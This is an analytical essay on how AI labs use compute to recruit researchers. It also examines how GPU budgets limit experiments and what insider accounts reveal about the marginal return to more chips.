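Labs were recruiting with chips well before Meta's 2025 hiring campaign. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, described a few "GPU-rich" firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, where a single researcher could use hundreds or thousands of them for a pet project. They wrote that top researchers around San Francisco were bragging about their GPU counts, and that this was directly influencing where people chose to work. Meta was already using its chips to recruit, but it was also losing much of the Llama team, partly over a fight about compute. A company can therefore own many chips and still leave its researchers feeling short of them.

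Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, says he tried to hire a researcher from Meta, who told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100 GPUs. At about $30,000 each, those would have cost roughly $300 million. Srinivas is the only source for the story, and the impossible condition may have been a friendly way to say no, but the researcher did cite chips rather than salary.

Mark Zuckerberg made the same point as an employer in July 2025, while hiring for his new superintelligence team. He said recruits ask for the fewest people reporting to them and "the most GPUs". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, he also called having "basically the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage for doing the work and attracting the best people. In a post quoted by TweakTown, he promised to invest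 hundreds of billions of dollars in compute.

He had good reasons to talk about chips. The Information introduced its interview with him by asking why a researcher would join Meta, apart from the $100 million pay packages. Research is a more flattering answer than money for everyone involved, and it also gave investors another reason to accept his spending on data centres. The claim may still be true, but he was making the offer, and recruits may not tell a future employer their real reasons for joining.

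Zuckerberg argued that even very high pay is small compared with the investment in computing power, in remarks quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Paying 50 researchers $20 million a year each would cost Meta $1 billion, or about 1.5% of the $65 billion maximum it planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Recruiters similarly argue that one top researcher who improves a training method may save compute worth tens of millions, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI pay (宁, 2026). Such a person is worth more to a lab with more chips, so the labs that can offer the most compute can often justify the highest pay as well. This makes it hard to tell whether a recruit came for the compute or the pay.

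### What the average hides

Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs and 1,000 researchers, an average of 100 each. If it reserves 80% of the GPUs for serving customers and one large training run, 20,000 are left, or 20 per researcher. If the leadership then gives 15,000 of those to its favoured projects, which employ 100 people, those people have 150 each, and the other 900 researchers share 5,000, fewer than six each. A recruit who joined because of the 100 GPUs would probably be disappointed, unless she had secured a place on a favoured project beforehand.

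Even a careful calculation of GPUs per researcher, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, is still misleading. The chips used for a large training run count as research and development, so they raise the average, but almost no researcher can use them to try out their own ideas.

A lab can also raise the ratio by employing fewer researchers. If half of the 1,000 leave, the average doubles to 200 GPUs. Each remaining researcher can run more experiments, but the lab as a whole can't. It gains only if those who stay choose better experiments or waste less time coordinating with each other. Zuckerberg believes they do. He told The Information that he wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head".

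Meta also cut 600 jobs at Superintelligence Labs in late 2025, according to a headline collected by TBPN Digest. If many of the 600 were researchers, the cut noticeably increased compute per researcher.

OpenAI had an average of about 1,700 H100 equivalents per researcher at the end of 2025, assuming that half of its capacity went to research and development. If Meta's lab also used half of its 1 million H100 equivalents for research and development, it could beat that average only with fewer than about 300 researchers. If it used all of them, the limit would be just under 600. The lab probably had more researchers than that, since it could lay off 600 people and carry on. Meta's claim is therefore believable for TBD Lab, the small team to which Meta applied it when the Financial Times asked, but not for Meta's AI researchers as a whole. These estimates are rough, and Meta's capacity is growing.

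The analysts Patel and Nishball counted Meta among the firms with the highest ratios of compute to researchers in 2023. Two years later their firm, SemiAnalysis, wrote that Meta was going "from GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis". Both descriptions may have been fair, because whether a lab counts as rich depends on how much compute its rivals have. An advantage in chips can disappear within a year or two, while a researcher's shares often take several years to vest fully.

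Some ratios are even less useful to a candidate. In June 2026, Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures, divided roughly $10 billion in annual compute spending by 5,000 employees to estimate that Anthropic spends about $2 million a year per employee. Anthropic has since spent nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. His total also includes the chips that serve customers, and his headcount includes people who never run an experiment.

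### Who came and who stayed

The offer brought people in. Alexandr Wang, who leads the new lab, published a list of 11 recent recruits in the summer of 2025, and seven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ngo (2025) reports in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* that Meta also hired three researchers who had helped to launch OpenAI's Zurich office. OpenAI had more total compute than almost anyone, so these people weren't leaving a lab with few chips. They may have expected a larger share at Meta, but Meta was also offering them a great deal of money.

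A year later, Meta's lab had produced its first new model, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) calls it the company's most credible model yet, but also mentions early research problems and internal politics.

Keeping people has been harder. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some of the new hires had left quickly, and Yann LeCun left that November. 宁 cites figures from the data provider People in AI, according to which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. By that count, Meta ended a very expensive year of recruiting with seven fewer research scientists. But the losses can include people Meta dismissed, and the figures cover research scientists across the company, many of whom may never have had the compute that Zuckerberg advertised. They therefore don't prove that the offer failed for the people who received it.

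In the same data, the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150%, and their median time at the company was only 0.8 years. The short median mostly reflects hiring rather than high turnover. If a group grows from 100 people to 250 in a year, at least 150 of them have been there for less than a year, so the median has to be below one year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, so spending per researcher probably rose too, and the growth in staff is not evidence that compute is unimportant.

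OpenAI's Mark Chen has made the best-known argument against Meta's offer. He told Core Memory that Meta approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and all of them declined. He said OpenAI didn't match Meta "dollar for dollar" and that people were happy to stay even though Meta offered several times more pay. He also said he had never heard anyone, including those who had left for Meta, say it would be first to build artificial general intelligence.

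If he's right, neither the money nor the chips outweighed confidence in OpenAI's research. But Chen was defending his lab after Meta's recruiting push, and his direct reports are senior leaders who probably have a say in who gets OpenAI's chips. An offer of compute would mean less to them than to a junior researcher waiting for chips. OpenAI also did more about pay than his account suggests. In June 2025 he wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home" and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Staff who stayed may have earned less than Meta was offering but perhaps still got a raise.

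Several employees of Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with employees at the start-up, but didn't work there, told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Returning to OpenAI probably also meant more compute, but the researcher apparently didn't consider that the main attraction.

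*Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an escalation from unlimited compute to $100 million signing bonuses and then to soup, which Zuckerberg delivered to researchers by hand and Chen now sends too. This suggests that compute alone did not win researchers over. Candidates have less reason to choose a lab for its compute once every serious bidder has a large cluster. According to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, learned that a sought-after candidate had trained as a violinist and gave him an unusual stringed instrument. Its head of recruiting thinks this sort of attention makes the difference, though a recruiter has an interest in believing so.

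### More chips or more control?

Anna Goldie's departure from Google comes closest to separating the amount of compute from other reasons for leaving. When she was about to leave DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more computing power to stay, according to The Star. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with her colleague Azalia Mirhoseini. She won't say how much compute the company has obtained, only that it is on a par with what Google had offered. If so, she didn't leave to get more chips, but she and Mirhoseini now decide how to use the ones they have.

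Other things changed as well. Goldie is a founder of Ricursive, which has raised $335 million, and her stake may be worth far more than a salary. It is also unclear whether Google's offer was for her alone or for a team, while Ricursive's chips have to be shared among everyone it hires. The full $335 million would rent about 19,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, but the company has to pay its staff too. Goldie also has an interest in telling recruits that compute is easy to find outside Google.

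Google's offer shows that it could find more chips for Goldie once she was about to resign. If those chips were already in use, another project would have lost them. A lab that often makes such offers teaches its researchers to seek outside offers. Compute then shifts towards the people most willing to leave, who don't necessarily have the best experiments. Chen says that researchers at OpenAI already try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, and a credible threat to resign would strengthen their bargaining position.

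A bigger allocation helps a researcher who needs 2,000 chips and has 200. A researcher who has 2,000 but can use them only to improve the flagship model, or might lose them next quarter, wants control over them instead. To grant that control, the lab's leaders have to give up some of their freedom to change priorities. If they are worried about falling behind, they will find that harder than giving up a few thousand chips.

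Most of the named people who left Google for start-ups seem to have wanted control over computing power at least as much as they wanted more of it. Ioannis Antonoglou disagreed with how Google divided Gemini's chips, and Andrew Dai valued compute that nobody could take away. Dai now looks for researchers who have worked with limited resources, so he evidently doesn't expect to outspend Google. Three researchers left Meta in 2024 to found Yutori, which works on AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Their start-up very likely has much less computing power than Meta.

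Founders are a biased sample, though, because they tend to care about making their own decisions. Researchers who move from one large lab to another may simply want bigger experiments. The researcher in Srinivas's story asked for 10,000 H100s, but might have been less interested in them if someone else had controlled them.

Meta offered researchers few people to manage, which leaves more time for their own work, and a small team, where fewer people compete for chips. But a high average number of chips per researcher doesn't prevent the internal competition that some of Meta's recruits reportedly resented. To prevent it, Meta would have to promise individual researchers a set number of chips for a stated period, and its public statements contain nothing that specific.

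### Budgets for running AI agents

In 2026, candidates also began to ask how much computing power they would get to run AI agents, which write code and carry out tasks with little supervision. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that people interviewing for his team often asked how much "dedicated inference compute" they would have, according to TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute*. Greg Brockman added in February that the inference compute available to engineers increasingly determines how productive they are at writing software.

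An agent budget is a different resource from the GPUs in Zuckerberg's offer. It covers running finished models, is usually measured in tokens, and can't be used to train a new model. A researcher may need both. If her agents write ten experiments a day but she has chips to run only two, more tokens won't help her much.

In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he could imagine giving every engineer tokens worth about half of their base pay on top of it, and that the number of tokens that come with a job had become "one of the recruiting tools in Silicon Valley" (Angelo (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough*). On a podcast the same week, he said an engineer or AI researcher paid $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year, and that he would be furious if they used only $5,000 worth (Buntz (2026), *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers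 should spend at least*). That makes the tokens sound more like a work requirement than a benefit.

Huang's company sells the chips that produce tokens, and OpenAI sells the tokens, so both benefit if people come to see a large token budget as a normal part of a good job. Tunguz, who invests in technology companies, helped to popularise the idea. In his example, a software engineer earning $375,000 also gets $100,000 in inference, 21% of the total cost. Such budgets still seem rare, judging by his own later figures. The top 1% of companies spend $89,000 per engineer per year on AI, and the median company spends $137.

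Sottiaux provides the best evidence that candidates ask about these budgets, since they ask him directly, but he was describing applicants to one team at a company that builds AI. It's less clear how often companies put a figure in an offer. Peter Gostev of Arena, a start-up that measures the performance of models, proposed in March that job advertisements list a token budget beside the salary range, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Buzzing About This New Idea* (2026). His proposal suggests that the practice wasn't yet common.

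One reader replied on Slashdot that something an employee needs to do the job isn't compensation. Tokens indeed aren't pay, because an engineer can't save them or take them to her next employer. But good tools can still attract people, and researchers have long cared about their equipment. If agents let an engineer finish twice as much work, she may also be promoted sooner.

Companies can withdraw token budgets quickly. Engineers at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal leaderboards of token use, according to a March New York Times report relayed by the recruitment site Zero G Talent. By June, Meta was telling staff that it would ration tokens. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026), a secondhand source, reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October. Over 250 working days, that would reduce an engineer's budget by a third, from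 $75,000 to $50,000. A candidate who accepts a job because of its token budget usually has no contract that protects that budget.

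## How does a compute budget limit the number of experiments?

A month on 10,000 GPUs is enough for 3,600 small experiments or 36 large ones. Labs need small experiments to try many ideas, because most fail, and large ones because some ideas that work on a small model do nothing for a large one. A lab's shortage of chips therefore depends on how large an experiment must be before researchers can trust the result, and prominent researchers disagree about that.

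### From an idea to the final run

Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leaders of Google's Gemini project, described the research process to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in about December 2024. A researcher has an idea, such as a different way for the model to update its parameters, and writes it into a simple copy of the training code. She trains a small model with the change and a second without it, called the baseline, and compares the two. Dean said such a run might take an hour or two. Shazeer's dream is to wake up with an idea, code it in a day and get the first results in a day, which he thinks is very achievable at small scale.

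If the change helps, she tries it on a medium-sized model and then on a larger one. Most ideas fail at the start. The team adds those that pass to a shared version of the next model to check whether they also work together, and the leaders then choose the recipe for the final training run. They may leave out a change that works, because every addition makes the system more complex, which Shazeer said slows things down and adds risk. He also said that every researcher wants their own inventions included.

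The final run is also an experiment, but Shazeer pointed out that its sample size is one. If the result is disappointing, the lab can't spare the compute to repeat the run with one thing changed. Instead, a group of talented people studies the results together until someone works out what happened.

### Dividing the budget

The basic relation is a division:

number of experiments = compute budget ÷ compute per experiment

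In the example, the budget is 10,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 million to rent. The lab can run 3,600 experiments that take 2,000 GPU-hours ($4,000) each, or 36 that take 200,000 GPU-hours ($400,000) each.

Larger experiments also give researchers fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next test. If each small experiment uses 100 GPUs for 20 hours, the lab can run 100 at a time and finish 36 rounds in a month. If each experiment instead uses 1,000 GPUs for 200 hours, the lab can run ten at a time and finish three rounds. The remaining five days are too short for a fourth round, so only 30 of the 36 large experiments finish within the month.

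The division gives the maximum number of experiments, since somebody also has to prepare them. Suppose the lab has 200 researchers, and each can prepare one small experiment a week. Together they run about 860 in a month, which takes less than a quarter of the GPU-hours, so the limit is the researchers' time. If all 200 want large experiments instead, fewer than one in five gets one that month, and the others wait for chips. A real lab runs both sizes at once, and the large experiments use the GPU-hours that the small ones leave.

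The budget can also change while a researcher waits. Priorities at Google can shift with little notice, according to a CNBC source cited in The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. A researcher whose large experiment is next in line may then have to start waiting again.

### What eight researchers told Epoch AI in 2024

In interviews that Epoch AI published in August 2024, researchers who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them, while those involved in large-scale runs described that work as a serious challenge. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. He found them through their publications, professional contacts and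 referrals, so they weren't a random sample.

Owen asked the participants to describe a typical working day and say which of their tasks AI might automate within five years. He also showed them two test tasks for AI systems. One was to modify an existing model to use sparse attention, which lets it process only part of a text at a time. The other was to fix a timing bug in code for Nvidia's GPUs. The participants estimated how much of their own work an AI would take over if it could do such tasks.

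All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. One guessed that debugging took about 70% of his or her coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this took little time by itself. An idea that takes an afternoon to think of can still determine whether months of work are worthwhile.

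Three of the eight brought up compute as a limit. They said that AI systems doing research would also need computing power, and a lab might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models. Others described how rationing works in practice. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. Another had to launch batches of experiments and make sure cluster faults didn't stop them midway.

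These interviews are good evidence of how researchers spent their time in 2024, but weak evidence of how short of compute they were. None of Owen's prepared questions were about compute, so the five participants who didn't mention it as a limit may still have been short of it. Also, most participants didn't work at the labs with the largest budgets.

The balance has probably shifted since then. OpenAI's researchers now do most of their coding with the company's models, and *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at DeepMind choose and run some experiments for the next Gemini. If code takes less time to write, people should be waiting for chips more often. Newer interviews could confirm this. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff for a 2026 study, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

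### Why a bigger budget may not buy more answers

Suppose a lab trusts a test only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the next final run. If that run will take 20 million GPU-hours, each test takes 200,000, and the budget of 7.2 million covers 36 tests. A year later, the budget has tripled to 21.6 million, but the planned run has also tripled, to 60 million. Each test now takes 600,000 GPU-hours, so the lab can still run 36. If the final run instead grows fivefold while the budget triples, the number drops to 21.

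The budget in the example, 10,000 GPUs for a month, would allow few large experiments at a leading lab. The training run for GPT-4.5 took about 86 million chip-hours, by the low end of Epoch AI's guess. A test at 1% of that scale would take 860,000 chip-hours, so the budget would be enough for eight.

A larger budget allows more experiments of a fixed size. The tripled budget is enough for 10,800 of the small ones, and Shazeer estimated that top labs probably have a million times as much compute as it took to train the original transformer. It is less clear what a lab can learn from so many small tests.

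Dean thinks a lab can learn a lot from small experiments. He said it's very helpful to have a problem at a thousandth of full scale, vet 100,000 ideas on it and scale up the promising ones. He didn't say whether he meant a thousandth of the compute or a model a thousandth of the size, trained on a thousandth of the text. In the first case, the vetting would take as much compute as 100 final runs, which is more than any lab could manage. In the second, each test would need only about a millionth of the compute of a final run, so all 100,000 would take about a tenth of one. A lab could easily do that, but a model that small is less likely to behave like the one the lab wants to build.

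Shazeer complained that everyone seems to want to run their experiments at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem". But researchers have a sensible reason to want this. At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki asks whether a method will hold up at larger scale before he gives it priority, and a large test is the most convincing evidence. A researcher who asks for more chips than she strictly needs may be responding to how her lab ranks projects.

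### Why small tests can mislead

A new method can outperform the standard one in every small test and still do worse at large scale. In a made-up example, the standard method's error falls by 10% each time compute grows tenfold. The new method starts with a 5% lower error, but its error falls by only 8% each time.

| Compute, relative to the smallest test | Error with the standard method | Error with the new method |
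|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 |
| 10 | 90 | 87.4 |
| 100 | 81 | 80.4 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 74.0 |

The new method looks better until compute reaches a little over 200 times the amount used in the smallest test. A lab that tested only at the smallest size would use the method in its final run and get a worse model.

A lab can also make the opposite mistake and drop an idea that would have worked on a larger model. One of Owen's participants mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models but now work on large ones. A lab that drops every idea that fails its small test will never find such methods, and this mistake is harder to notice because the lab's records won't show what it missed.

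Changes that work separately may also fail together. Patel asked how often this happens, and Shazeer replied offhand, "50% of the time". It isn't clear whether he meant half of all changes or half of the attempts to combine several, but either rate would waste a lot of compute. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and testing every combination at 200,000 GPU-hours each would take about 205 million GPU-hours, 28 times the monthly budget in the example. Teams instead bundle the promising changes, run the bundle and try to work out what went wrong if the result is disappointing.

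Large runs also introduce their own faults. Shazeer said a team may have stored numbers with too little precision in some part of the model, or the data may be bad. Dean added that a single faulty machine can corrupt the calculations. These faults make the model slightly worse without stopping the run, so the team may not notice them and may blame a good method instead. Shazeer said bugs also sometimes improve a model, and researchers discover something they had never had the budget to try at scale.

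### Making a budget go further

Researchers can often predict the result of a large run from the trend across several small ones. They commonly describe the error as a × C^(−b), where C is the compute, a sets the starting level and b measures how quickly the error falls. In the table, b is about 0.046 for the standard method and 0.036 for the new one. Researchers can calculate both values from just the two smallest tests of each method, which use about 1% as much compute as the largest test.

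But small measurement errors grow when researchers extend the trend that far. If the new method's second result had been 86.9 instead of 87.4, the predicted error at the largest size would be 72.7, and the new method would appear better. Such trends are also better established for some kinds of training than for others. In another interview, Patel said that pre-training followed a trend almost like a law of physics, and that he knew of nothing as clean for the methods that might come next.

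Another way to save compute is to test many ideas cheaply and move only the best ones up to larger tests. The lab in the example could divide its 7.2 million GPU-hours like this:

| Size of test | Ideas tested | GPU-hours per test | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Medium | 100 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Large | 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million |

Shazeer said that even an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has perhaps a 2% chance of working. At that rate, 20 of the 1,000 ideas are good. If the lab used its whole budget for 36 large tests of ideas picked at random, it would expect to find fewer than one of them. With the staged tests, it could find ten even if the small test wrongly rejected half of the good ideas, as long as the medium test made no mistakes. But if results from the small and medium tests didn't predict how ideas would work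 in large models, the 16 large tests would be no better than random picks. The lab would then expect to find only about a third of one good idea, fewer than if it had skipped the earlier stages and run 36 large tests.

Stopping runs early also lets a budget cover more experiments. If researchers stop half of their large experiments a quarter of the way through because the results look poor, the average experiment uses 125,000 GPU-hours instead of 200,000, and the budget covers 57 experiments instead of 36. They risk stopping a method that learns slowly at first but would have ended up ahead.

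A lab can also save compute by sharing baselines. If every researcher trains her own, 3,600 small runs give 1,800 comparisons. If everyone uses the same baseline, the lab gets nearly 3,600. This requires everyone to start from the same code and data and to be able to reproduce each other's runs. Shazeer recalled that under an older way of training at Google, results could depend on whether a web crawler was running on the same machine. But if somebody sets up the shared baseline badly, every change tested against it will look better than it is.

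Choosing better experiments saves the most compute, if people can do it. If the share of ideas that are good rises from 2% to 4%, a lab finds the same number of good ideas with half the tests. One of Owen's participants tries to design each experiment with two distinct outcomes that support different hypotheses, so that either result is useful.

### Are ideas or chips the scarcer resource?

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, thinks a lack of good ideas holds research back more than it used to. He told Patel in an interview released on 25 November 2025 that progress requires ideas and the compute and engineering to bring them to life. He said people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas computers are now so large that it isn't obvious anyone needs much more compute to prove an idea. He blamed the industry's focus on scale for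 everyone doing the same thing, so that there are "more companies than ideas".

Sutskever cited past breakthroughs as evidence. He and his co-authors trained AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition model that helped start the current boom, on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he reckoned were equal to about two of today's. He also thought one could argue that the reasoning in OpenAI's o1 wasn't especially compute-heavy.

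These examples show that researchers can demonstrate a good idea on little hardware, but not how much compute it takes to find one, because he picked ideas that had already succeeded. If one idea in 50 works, finding it takes about 50 experiments, even if the successful one needs little compute. His examples also can't include ideas that needed a test too large for anyone to run in 2012 or 2017.

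Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working as they used more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer with less compute than the big labs. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and had more research compute than people might think, because the big labs use much of theirs to serve customers and develop product features. He didn't think SSI needed the largest possible scale to prove something different.

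Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that OpenAI's compute is fragmented because it has more kinds of models and more projects. OpenAI does have about 300 projects, but it can still move a large share of its experiment budget to one that starts to look like a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, and SSI has no such reserve.

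Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive as of early 2026, called compute "the big one" when an interviewer on the 20VC podcast asked about bottlenecks. According to the transcript in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he said that a lab needs chips for experiments as well as for bigger models. Researchers have to test a new idea "at a reasonable scale", or it won't hold when they put it into the main system. A lab with many researchers and many new ideas therefore needs a lot of compute.

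Hassabis doesn't think scale alone is enough. He saw perhaps a 50% chance that today's approach is missing something that will require new breakthroughs. He expected labs that can invent new algorithms to pull ahead as the old ideas stop producing gains. In January he had told Big Technology that DeepMind could pursue both current methods and "blue sky ideas" as hard as possible. Sutskever conceded that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach.

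Both men had an interest in their answers. SSI can't outspend Google, so Sutskever needs investors and recruits to believe that it doesn't have to. Hassabis led a lab with one of the world's largest supplies of chips, and if every idea needs a large test, small rivals are at a disadvantage. But when Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, asked him about shortages such as memory chips, he said it might be good for AI to advance less quickly, so he wasn't simply lobbying for more. He may also not have been closely involved in the daily competition for chips, since The Decoder cites a Semafor report that he had handed over day-to-day management by then.

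Which of them is right depends on how much compute a useful experiment takes. If two modern GPUs running for a week are enough to prove an idea, each test takes 336 GPU-hours, and the budget in the example covers about 21,000 tests a month. No lab has that many good ideas, so Sutskever would be right. If a useful test takes 1% of the compute of a run like GPT-4.5's, the same budget covers only eight, and Hassabis would be right, because almost any research team has more than eight ideas. A lab can face both situations at once, with plenty of chips for first tests but too few to check which results hold at scale.

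If Sutskever is right, the next major method should first appear in experiments that a well-funded start-up can run, and extra chips should do little for a lab that keeps trying the same ideas. If Hassabis is right, methods that look impressive at a start-up should often fail in the largest models, and most of the lasting ones should come from labs that can run many large tests. SSI's record will be only rough evidence, because the company could fail through bad ideas or bad management as easily as through a lack of chips. The labs could learn more from their own records by counting how many methods that did well in small tests still helped at the next size up, and how many rejected ideas worked when someone tried them on a larger model anyway.

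## What do the accounts reveal about the marginal return to compute?

The accounts are good evidence that more computing power would speed up research at the big labs, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure. The most specific guess came from a researcher on Google's Gemini team in 2024, and it implies that doubling the compute would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Labs' spending on chips and staff suggests a similar figure, but only under assumptions that hold poorly. Most of the other testimony shows that people wanted more chips, not how much those chips would have sped up research.

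### Average, marginal and private returns

The average return to compute is the total value a lab gets from its chips divided by the number of chips. The marginal return is the value one more chip would add. A lab that uses its first chips for its best ideas will have a high average return even if the next chip would add very little.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much another dollar of compute would have brought in. Anthropic had ordered the capacity long before, and the amount didn't vary with demand during the quarter, so when demand surged, the company earned more from the same chips. An extra dollar of compute might have earned more than $2.08, since customers were waiting, or less, if it had gone to an experiment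 that failed.

A team and its lab can also value the same chip differently. Suppose two teams have equally good methods and the next model can use only one. Extra chips help one team finish first, which could earn its members a promotion, but the lab gets an equally good model either way. In other cases the lab gains more than the team. When a team's careful experiment shows that an idea doesn't work, the team has no success to show, but the lab saves the compute that five other teams would have used to test the same idea.

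### Why everyone wants more GPUs

At $2 an hour, a GPU costs a lab about $1,440 a month, but the research team using it usually pays nothing. The team will therefore keep asking for GPUs until one more is worth almost nothing to it. If another GPU would bring $100 worth of progress in a month, the team benefits from asking for it, but the lab loses $1,340 by saying yes.

Nearly any lab will have a queue for GPUs, however many it owns. The queue shows that another chip would be worth something to the waiting teams, but not that it would be worth $1,440 to the lab. Greg Brockman says that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about allocation, but that could be true whether doubling the compute would nearly double the pace of research or barely change it.

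Asking for compute has some downsides, because somebody has to write the proposal and a manager who exaggerates every request loses credibility. Under Google Brain's credit system, researchers also had to give something up.

The prices companies pay each other for compute are better evidence. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic rents compute at short notice, which usually costs more per unit, so it must value some extra chips above the normal price, though perhaps only for serving customers. Google, by contrast, has sold large amounts of TPU capacity to rival labs on long contracts. Its leaders presumably expected the money to be worth more than what DeepMind would have done with the chips. SemiAnalysis thinks they were wrong and lacked conviction. It believes Meta and SpaceX rent out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for their researchers. If SemiAnalysis is right,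 Google's sales reflect its leaders' caution more than the value of research chips.

Anthropic's revenue offers another way to estimate the value of the compute its researchers use. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. It says that customers want more than it can supply. If so, moving a dollar of compute from research to serving should bring in several dollars, even after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic still kept about two thirds of its compute for research, training and internal use, so its leaders must expect that work to be worth a great deal.

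But the $7 is also an average. The customers who are still waiting may be those who would pay least, and Anthropic might have to lower its prices to sell much more capacity. The figure is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe about research, but not of whether they are right.

### How to divide 900 chips

In an imaginary lab, three teams work on coding, vision and speech. The table shows how much progress each team would make with each additional 100 chips, in points on a scale the lab cares about. The gains fall because each team tries its best ideas first.

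| Team | First 100 chips | Next 100 | Next 100 | Next 100 | Next 100 | Next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Speech | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

To get the most from its 900 chips, the lab should give each batch of 100 to whichever team would gain the most. Coding then ends up with 400 chips, vision with 300 and speech with 200, and the lab makes 107 points of progress. This split is efficient because the last 100 chips yield 8 points in every team. If they yielded 12 in one team and 4 in another, the lab could gain 8 points by moving 100 chips from the second team to the first.

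Coding gets twice as many chips as speech, although the last batch is equally valuable to both. So a team with a large allocation doesn't necessarily have a higher marginal return than a team with a small one. The average return in this lab is about 12 points per 100 chips, but another 100 chips would add only 6 points, even if they went to the team that would gain the most from them.

If chips are free, each team asks for 500, since even the fifth batch does some good. The lab then has requests for 1,500 chips and can meet only 60% of them. Meeting the rest would take 600 more chips but add just 23 points. That is 67% more compute for 21% more progress, so the shortage is less severe than it sounds.

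Now suppose the head of the speech team is very persuasive and gets 400 chips, leaving coding with 200 and vision with 300. Progress falls from 107 points to 97. The lab could recover those 10 points without buying anything, by taking back the 200 chips that the speech team won by lobbying. If it instead bought another 100 chips and the speech team won those too, it would gain only 2 points. But the coding team can truthfully complain that giving it another 100 chips would yield 12 points, twice as much as in the efficient lab, so anyone who interviewed only that team would conclude that the lab urgently needed more compute.

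A lab could try to avoid the politics by cutting every request by the same percentage. With honest requests, each team gets 300 chips and the lab makes 105 points of progress, almost as many as with the best split. But if the speech team asks for 1,000 chips instead of 500, it gets 450, the other two get 225 each, and progress drops to about 95. The other teams will probably exaggerate as well next time, and the requests will become useless as evidence.

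Insider accounts suggest that the marginal return to compute varies within a lab. OpenAI's Mark Chen has talked about researchers who seek backroom deals for GPUs, and Google offered Anna Goldie more compute once she was about to leave. Both would be surprising if an extra chip already added the same research output wherever it was used. Economists often assume that labs allocate compute this efficiently. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, assumes that a lab divides its people and compute to maximise research output, as a profit-maximising company would. This is a reasonable simplification because the model is about something else.

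The example also leaves out experiments that need a minimum number of chips, the kind that Jakub Pachocki's reserved compute at OpenAI is meant to protect. A lab can't find the best way to divide chips among those experiments by moving a few at a time, so it has to compare whole projects.

### "Maybe five times faster"

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Gemini at Google, how much more effective a researcher he would be with ten times as many H100s for his experiments. Douglas guessed, with several hedges, that a tenfold increase in compute would make Gemini's progress "maybe five times faster", according to the transcript in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*.

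Patel replied that this was an elasticity of 0.5. He seems to have divided five by ten, but an elasticity compares percentage changes, and for large changes that means using logarithms:

elasticity = log(5) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.7

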